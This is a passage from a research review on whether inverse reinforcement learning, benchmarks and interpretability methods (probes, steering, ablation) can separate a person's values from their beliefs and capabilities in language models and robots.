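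Each language model was instructed to act on one of 23 sets of priorities. The inferred weights correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. But when a language model was told to care only about the environment, its inferred environmental weight averaged 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. The instructions are an imperfect standard, because a language model may not adopt the priorities it receives. The low figure could mean that the language model gave the environment less weight in that game, or that the inference counted some of its errors as preferences.

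Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than holding the preferences at their instructed values or assuming nearly perfect choice. Given Shah and colleagues' results, better prediction is weak evidence that the model separated the two correctly. Abels and colleagues themselves say that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation, and that if a partner's behaviour were unknown, the model could misclassify wrong expectations about the partner as preferences.

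### Making each part respond to a different change

Another approach is to build the model so that its parts have to do different jobs when something changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still work after the environment changed. They trained one network to tell real demonstrations from imitations, while a second learned to produce better imitations. The first network's score for a step from state s to state s′ has the form

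g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here h absorbs any reward shaping, and g is the reward the researchers keep. Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward that depends only on the state is correct up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. The guarantee for their algorithm also requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

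Much of the separation comes from requiring rewards to depend only on states. In the tram example, the ride is an action, so such a reward can't include any pleasure in riding. Under this requirement, a person who takes the tram on 71% of evenings must want the meal, which is correct for one of the possible riders but wrong for the one who enjoys trams.

The method can work quite well where the requirement holds. Fu and colleagues recovered a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one that copied the original movements. But restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make imitation worse when the task stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah,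 the score was 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction, though the difference was much smaller on three other tasks.

*oIRL* (2020) extends the idea to behaviour made up of several sub-policies, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still relies on state-only rewards. The method separates rewards from the environment but not from the planner, because it assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally apart from softmax noise. It would therefore treat Alice's visit to the doughnut shop as evidence that she wanted a doughnut.

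In *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*, Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to separate human skills. They recorded 1,545 laps by 95 people in a racing simulator. The model represents each driver as a list of numbers divided into six slices, each for a skill such as vehicle handling or gaze control. It predicts a lap by blending typical novice and expert laps according to these numbers. During training, it sometimes replaces one slice with another driver's. The predicted lap must then match the other driver's measurements for that skill, such as the sideways force they reached in a handling drill.

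Without these swaps, the model predicted laps with the same error, 2.75. But the alignment ratio, which compares how well a slice predicts its own skill's measurements with how well it predicts those of other skills, fell from 3.25 to 1.24. Two other measures of separation fell less, from 0.93 to 0.89 and from 2.11 to 1.76. A model that used measurements without swaps reached a ratio of 2.40, so measurements alone didn't achieve the same separation. In a small baseball dataset extended with synthetic swings, the ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.42 without the swaps.

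The representation seems to capture skill, since its overall estimates agreed closely with a professional coach's ratings of 22 new drivers (a rank correlation of 0.81). But the model separates skills from each other, not from values. Schrum and colleagues list overcautious driving among the low-skill strategies in their novice laps. The model infers a new driver's skill from laps alone, so it could score someone who drives slowly because they hate crashing as someone who can't drive faster. A swap would help only if it exchanged what two drivers wanted without changing their skills, and the researchers would need to measure what the drivers wanted to check the result.

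### Which of two tied wants does a model follow?

Large language models can infer a person's preferences from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models infer when two explanations fit the examples perfectly. One is a "deep value", such as avoiding harm or seeking justice, and the other is a "shallow preference", such as liking formal language. The paper describes deep values as things people want to want on reflection, and shallow preferences as things they simply want. Both are values under the definition used here, so the benchmark tests whether a model can separate one want from another rather than from a belief or a skill.

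In the examples, a user might always choose an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. In the test, the writing styles are swapped, so the assistant that avoids harm writes informally and the one that promotes justice writes formally. The language model has to predict which one the user would choose.

The examples can't determine the answer. Suppose the user's log-odds of choosing an option are a times its advantage on the deep value plus b times its advantage on the shallow preference. In every example both advantages are 1, so the choices depend only on a + b. In the test one advantage is 1 and the other is −1, so the answer depends on a − b. A user who cares only about harm and one who cares only about formality would have produced the same examples, so the test measures the language model's inductive bias.

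The deep values came from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values. The researchers generated the shallow preferences with a language model and kept 20 that people had rated as shallow, widely applicable and neutral. They set the choices in eight areas, including healthcare and finance. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 examples and one test question.

Across 104,725 answers, nine models followed the deep value 30% of the time. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. The number of examples made almost no difference, as expected when each example repeats the same tie. In three of five comparisons, the smaller version of a model followed the deep value more often than the larger one. The rate also varied by value, from 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism to well below the average for others.

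The models kept some of their preference for the surface explanation even when the task was no longer ambiguous. They generalised the deep value only 33% of the time when explicitly told to do so. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. They did well when the researchers named the relevant values, so they could apply a value but had trouble inferring it from a pattern of choices.

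When people were told which value a user preferred, they predicted the user's choice 91% of the time. This test was meant to check that the options expressed the intended values, and it doesn't show how often people would follow the deep value if they saw only the tied examples. The nine models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the 30% figure may not apply to newer ones.

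Ashkinaze and colleagues call the perfect correlation a worst case. In ordinary records, someone who cares about avoiding harm will sometimes choose an informal assistant, and one such choice would help to separate a from b. The same design could test for beliefs if the examples tied a user's dislike of risk to a belief that one option is risky, and the test then included the information that the user has learned it isn't.

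### Do descriptions of values also carry beliefs?

Values written in words are easier to inspect than a list of numbers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A second language model used the profile to predict the same person's other ratings. The researchers trained only the second model. Their six datasets covered subjects such as political opinions, toxic comments and moral judgements.

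To measure how informative a profile was, they compared the second model's errors with those of a model given no information about the person. On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. These profiles were more informative than demographic details such as age and sex in every dataset that included those details, except a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor.

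But a profile can include beliefs and still predict ratings. Suppose two people oppose a new nuclear power station. One would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny risk of an accident. The other weighs safety against cost as most people do, but thinks accidents are common. The profile "puts safety before cost" could predict many of both people's answers, although it would misdescribe the second person's belief as a value. Training can make this worse, because the second language model learns to associate those words with the answers that usually go with them, including answers that come from beliefs about accidents.

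The researchers' results from grouping people suggest that this happens in practice. They gave everyone in a group the same profile, and two profiles were enough to keep 51% of the useful information in the opinion survey and 60% in a dataset on toxic language. Much of the information in a profile may therefore be which of two camps a person belongs to. Political camps differ in what they believe as well as in what they want, so a profile that identifies the camp can predict both.

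The power station example also suggests a test. Researchers could write profiles of both people, then show each person convincing evidence that accidents are rare and ask again whether they object. The first person should still object, while the second should mostly stop. A model that had stored the second person's belief as a value would predict that the second person would keep objecting.

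## What has been measured inside trained models?

The test with the power station uses only a model's predictions. Researchers can also search a model's internal activity for what a person wants or believes, and most of them use probes, steering or ablation. A probe tests only whether the value can be read out, which is the least demanding sense of separation. Steering changes the activity along a direction and can show that the output responds. Ablation removes the activity along a direction and can show that the model relies on that activity.

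Steering and ablation can also test the stronger claim that changing the value changes nothing else, but only if researchers check the outputs that should stay the same. Researchers also compare the directions for different properties, because whether a value has its own coordinates depends partly on geometry. None of these methods can establish identifiability, which isn't a property of a single model.

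### What a character believes

Beliefs are easier to study than wants, because an experimenter can write a story that settles what a character knows. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The probes recovered a character's belief from the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The probes' accuracy was also correlated across social reasoning tasks (0.85 to 0.90).

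*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how a model works out such a belief. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains. A second story puts Carla first and changes the drinks, so that the answer is tea. The researchers ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on both stories, then took its activity from just before the answer in the second run and copied it into the first.

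When they copied activity from after layer 56 (of 80), the model answered "tea", as expected if that activity already contained the answer. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activity in those layers evidently represented "the drink mentioned first", which was beer in Bob and Carla's original story.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model gives each character, container and drink a marker for its place in the order. With each drink, it also stores the markers of the matching character and container. When the question names Carla and her container, the model uses their markers to find the drink's marker, then uses that to retrieve the word for the drink. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further step adds information about what the observed character did. The model therefore seems to compute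 Carla's belief when the question arrives, rather than storing a complete list of her beliefs beforehand.

Nobody in the story about Bob and Carla believes anything false. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses sentences in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The "value" in the title is the content of a variable, such as "blue", rather than something a person wants, so "slot" alone is clearer than "value slot".

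The slot is a small part of the model's activity. Copying it from a sentence about a red cup into one about a blue cup changes the answer from blue to red. Steele and colleagues located it using only questions about belief, but it had nearly as much control over answers to questions about reality. Across three models, the transfer between the two kinds of question was 87% to 95% of full control. The slot therefore doesn't distinguish what Anna thinks from what is true.

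A different part of the model's activity, at the point where the question is asked, makes that distinction. When the researchers copied this part from a sentence about another object in another colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real colour every time, never to the other sentence's colour. They call this part a router, and found one for belief and another for reality. Removing the matching router from OLMo-2 reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to 0%, and about reality from 100% to 2%.

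The belief in the slot can be one the text states or one the model has to infer from what the character saw. When the model had to infer the belief, changing which of two painters the character had watched changed the answer about 99% of the time. When the text stated the belief, adding a clause about who saw what left the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases.

The study also shows that a probe can mislead about whether a model separates belief from reality at a given word. In one model, a probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the clause was about belief or reality, but changing the slot at that word affected both kinds of answer.

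In the example of the diner whose favourite dish may be sold out, steering the slot could change the model's answers about both whether the dish is sold out and what the diner thinks. Switching the router might be a way to ask what the diner would do if they knew the truth. But Steele and colleagues asked the model only about colours and materials, in short, fixed sentences. They did not test whether it combines what a person believes with what they want to predict what they will do.

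### When different kinds of goodness run together

Most experiments on values inside language models measure the model's own judgements rather than its representation of a particular person. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

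Several language models did much worse at separating moral from grammatical judgments. The correlation between their moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen's grammar ratings averaged −3.77 for a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 for a sentence about paying for clean water projects.

Another set of sentences mentioned a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen's ratings of economic worth had a correlation of 0.73 with how moral the action was, and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price. Its moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly, so the confusion affected its economic ratings but not its moral ones. The large commercial models did not confuse economic worth with morality in this way, although some of their smaller versions did.

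The correlation between the moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues matched the versions of the sentences for the probability the model assigned them. They did this because immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, and the models may have been reacting to that.

They then removed the activity along the moral direction. This had no reliable effect, so they reversed its sign instead. The reversal made Qwen's grammatical ratings more like people's and raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Its ratings of animal sizes, which served as a control, did not change consistently.

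The improvement varied between layers, and the 0.55 figure comes from the best one. Flipping is also harder to interpret than removal, because if moral content simply leaked into the price ratings, flipping the direction should have reversed its effect rather than removed it. The experiment is good evidence that the moral direction affects these other judgements, but not that the researchers isolated the cause of the confusion.

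### Steering one cultural value and moving another

Human wants are harder to judge by this standard because they really are correlated. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) used the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The researchers turned survey questions into dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then steered three small language models along one axis and measured how far the models' answers moved along both.

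Their entanglement ratio is the movement along the other axis divided by the movement along the intended one. Zero would be perfect control.

| Model | Steering alone | Steering with a country description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The ratio also depended on the setting. When the researchers steered Llama without a country description, the ratio was 0.52 for legal dilemmas and 0.81 for dilemmas about work.

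Across countries, people's positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474, so Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror a real dependency. If both axes had the same spread, that correlation would predict a ratio of about 0.47, but steering alone produced a considerably higher ratio. A correlation between countries also may not hold between people in the same country.

Whether the extra movement is an error depends on what other information the model has about the person. Suppose value and belief have a correlation of 0.8 across a population, as in the earlier example of keen people who are also hopeful. If the model is told only that someone's value is one standard deviation above average, it should predict that their belief is 0.8 standard deviations above average. But if the person has already stated their belief, raising the model's estimate of their value should not change its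 estimate of their belief. An entanglement ratio of 0.8 would be sensible in the first case and a mistake in the second. Dang and colleagues' ratio doesn't distinguish these cases. A better test would be to state a person's position on one axis, steer the model along the other, and check whether its estimate still matches the stated position.

How researchers construct a direction can also cause entanglement. Suppose a model stores value along direction **a** and belief along a completely separate direction **d**. A researcher subtracts the average activity for people one standard deviation below average in value from the average for people one standard deviation above. Because keen people are also more hopeful, the result is 2**a** + 1.6**d**. Steering along this direction shifts belief by 0.8 units for every unit of value, even though the model stores the two separately. The dilemma about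 holidays may have this problem, since an elective holiday is both less religious and more a matter of personal choice. Researchers could avoid such entanglement by choosing examples that balance the other factor.

### Do the directions form Schwartz's circle?

Some researchers test steering directions against the relationships between values. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, compatible values lie close together on a circle and conflicting ones lie opposite each other. For example, someone who cares about achievement is more likely to care about power too. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering directions for 20 values have the same arrangement. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the theory predicts a similarity of 0.95 between their directions, zero between directions for values a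 quarter of the circle apart, and −1 between directions for opposite values.

One study compared two families of steering methods on the language model Qwen3.5-9B. One family builds a direction from differences between the model's activity on text that expresses a value and on text that doesn't. The other adjusts a direction until it produces the desired output. The rank correlation with Schwartz's circle reached 0.51 for the first family and was between 0.03 and 0.12 for the second. The two families were about equally good at making the model express the intended value.

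This extends Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that different directions can have the same effect on a model's output. When the researchers steered one value, the directions from methods that matched the circle better also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. Testing only the intended value would not have revealed this difference between the directions.

The match was weaker in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, where the best correlation fell to 0.33. Larger models in the same family generally matched better, but overall ability predicted the match poorly. With the simplest method, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, while Qwen3.5-4B, a much weaker model, scored 0.41.

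A good match doesn't mean that the values are separate, because twenty completely independent directions, all at right angles to each other, would fail this test. The circle might also come from similar meanings in the descriptions rather than from what the model has learned about people's wants. For example, the descriptions of benevolence and of concern for all humanity both mention helping others. The result survived paraphrasing, which rules out exact wording as the cause but not similarity of meaning.

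Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found two directions for the same value. One came from answers in which a model expressed the value without being told to, and the other from answers to prompts telling it to prioritise that value. The two directions overlapped, and the shared parts for ten values formed clusters that fit Schwartz's broader groups of values.

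The part found only with prompts was similar across all ten values. Steering along it made the model follow unrelated instructions more closely, such as instructions about gender in a translation. A researcher who finds a direction by telling a model what someone cares about may therefore capture the model's tendency to follow the prompt along with the value. Models that predict people's behaviour from written value profiles could have the same problem.

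Like Sadeghi and Becker for truthfulness and sentiment, Han and colleagues found that good directions for reading values differ from good directions for steering them. Their probes detected the expression of a value with a score of about 0.95 out of 1. But steering Qwen2.5-7B along the probes' directions raised its scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 1.72, compared with 2.41 for steering along the plain difference between averages.

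### What steering does to ability

Stronger steering makes a model express the chosen value more, but it also worsens its performance on other tasks. Han and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as they increased the steering strength. For their main results, they used the strongest setting that lowered scores by less than five percentage points.

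Dang and colleagues measured how steering affected accuracy on 1,000 questions from a multilingual version of the test. Steering alone reduced accuracy from 58.5% to 56.1% in Llama, from 73.4% to 70.7% in Qwen and from 60.8% to 56.4% in Gemma. Gemma's accuracy fell to 53.0% when the researchers combined steering with a detailed description of a person from the target country. But the description alone reduced it to 56.2%, so steering didn't cause the whole loss.

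These scores measure the model's own ability, whereas the capability in the restaurant example is the diner's. A model could lose general knowledge without changing its estimate of how reliably the diner chooses. To test that estimate, researchers would have to steer the value the model attributes to the diner, then ask the model how often the same diner would pick the larger of two sums of money. A lower score on a knowledge test shows that steering affected more than values, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't separate a person's values from their skills.

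### Goals and movements in robots

Robots provide a more direct test of whether a goal can be separated from the ability to carry it out. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In some of these networks, a vision-language part processes the images and instruction, and a connected "action expert" generates the movements.

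The researchers recorded a network's activity during one task and inserted that activity into the network while the robot was doing another. In the SmolVLA network, inserting it into the action expert made the robot's movements resemble those from the recorded task in 78.6% of the steps where there was a clear difference, and the arm reached for the wrong place. Inserting it into the vision-language part had this effect in only 25.6% of such steps, and the arm mostly stalled.

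Editing the vision-language part could also select a goal. When the networks received no written instruction, such an edit restored the correct task in four of the five that use language, whereas random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The fifth network has no separate vision-language part. Grant and colleagues conclude that in networks with both a vision-language part and an action expert, the first selects the goal and the second carries it out.

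The evidence for that division is uneven and comes mainly from SmolVLA. In another network, π0.5, a probe identified the goal 76.4% of the time from the vision-language part, but still 62.6% of the time from the action expert. Engineers also built these networks in two parts, so the result doesn't show that a single network would develop the same division by itself. A "goal" here is the task that someone commanded, not something the robot wants or a prediction of what a person wants.

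The action expert's activity can also include an assumption about where an object is, as well as the skill of reaching it, much as the tram rider's habit included a belief about the route. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 to control a real robot arm, recorded the network's activity during a task, and then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. When they put the recorded activity back into the network, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, closing even if nothing was there. These physical tests covered one network and one pair of tasks, and all the comparisons between networks came from simulations.

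### All three in one experiment

None of these experiments varied values, beliefs and capabilities together. The studies of Carla and Anna varied beliefs without giving the characters competing wants or different levels of skill. The studies of cultural and basic values did not vary factual beliefs. The robot study came closest, but it varied the tasks the robot was given and the positions of objects, not a person's values and beliefs.

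Stories would make a joint test possible, because an experimenter can choose what a character wants, believes and can do. Doing the same for a language model's own wants and beliefs would be much harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what drives, if any, a language model has. When a model that only produces text contradicts itself, there may also be no action to indicate which statement it believes.

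For the restaurant example, researchers could write stories that cover every combination of high and low levels of the three factors. They could then find a direction for each factor, steer the model along it, and ask several questions about the same diner. If the model separated the factors and followed the logit rule, its answers for the reliable, keen diner should change as follows.

| Factor raised by steering | Most the diner would pay for a dish on the counter | Diner's estimate of the chance of finding it | How often the diner picks the larger of two sums | Chance of crossing town |
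|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Rises | Same | Same | Rises |
| Belief | Same | Rises | Same | Rises |
| Reliability | Same | Same | Rises | Rises |

The last column is the same in every row, so asking only about trips to the restaurant could not reveal which factor the researchers had changed.
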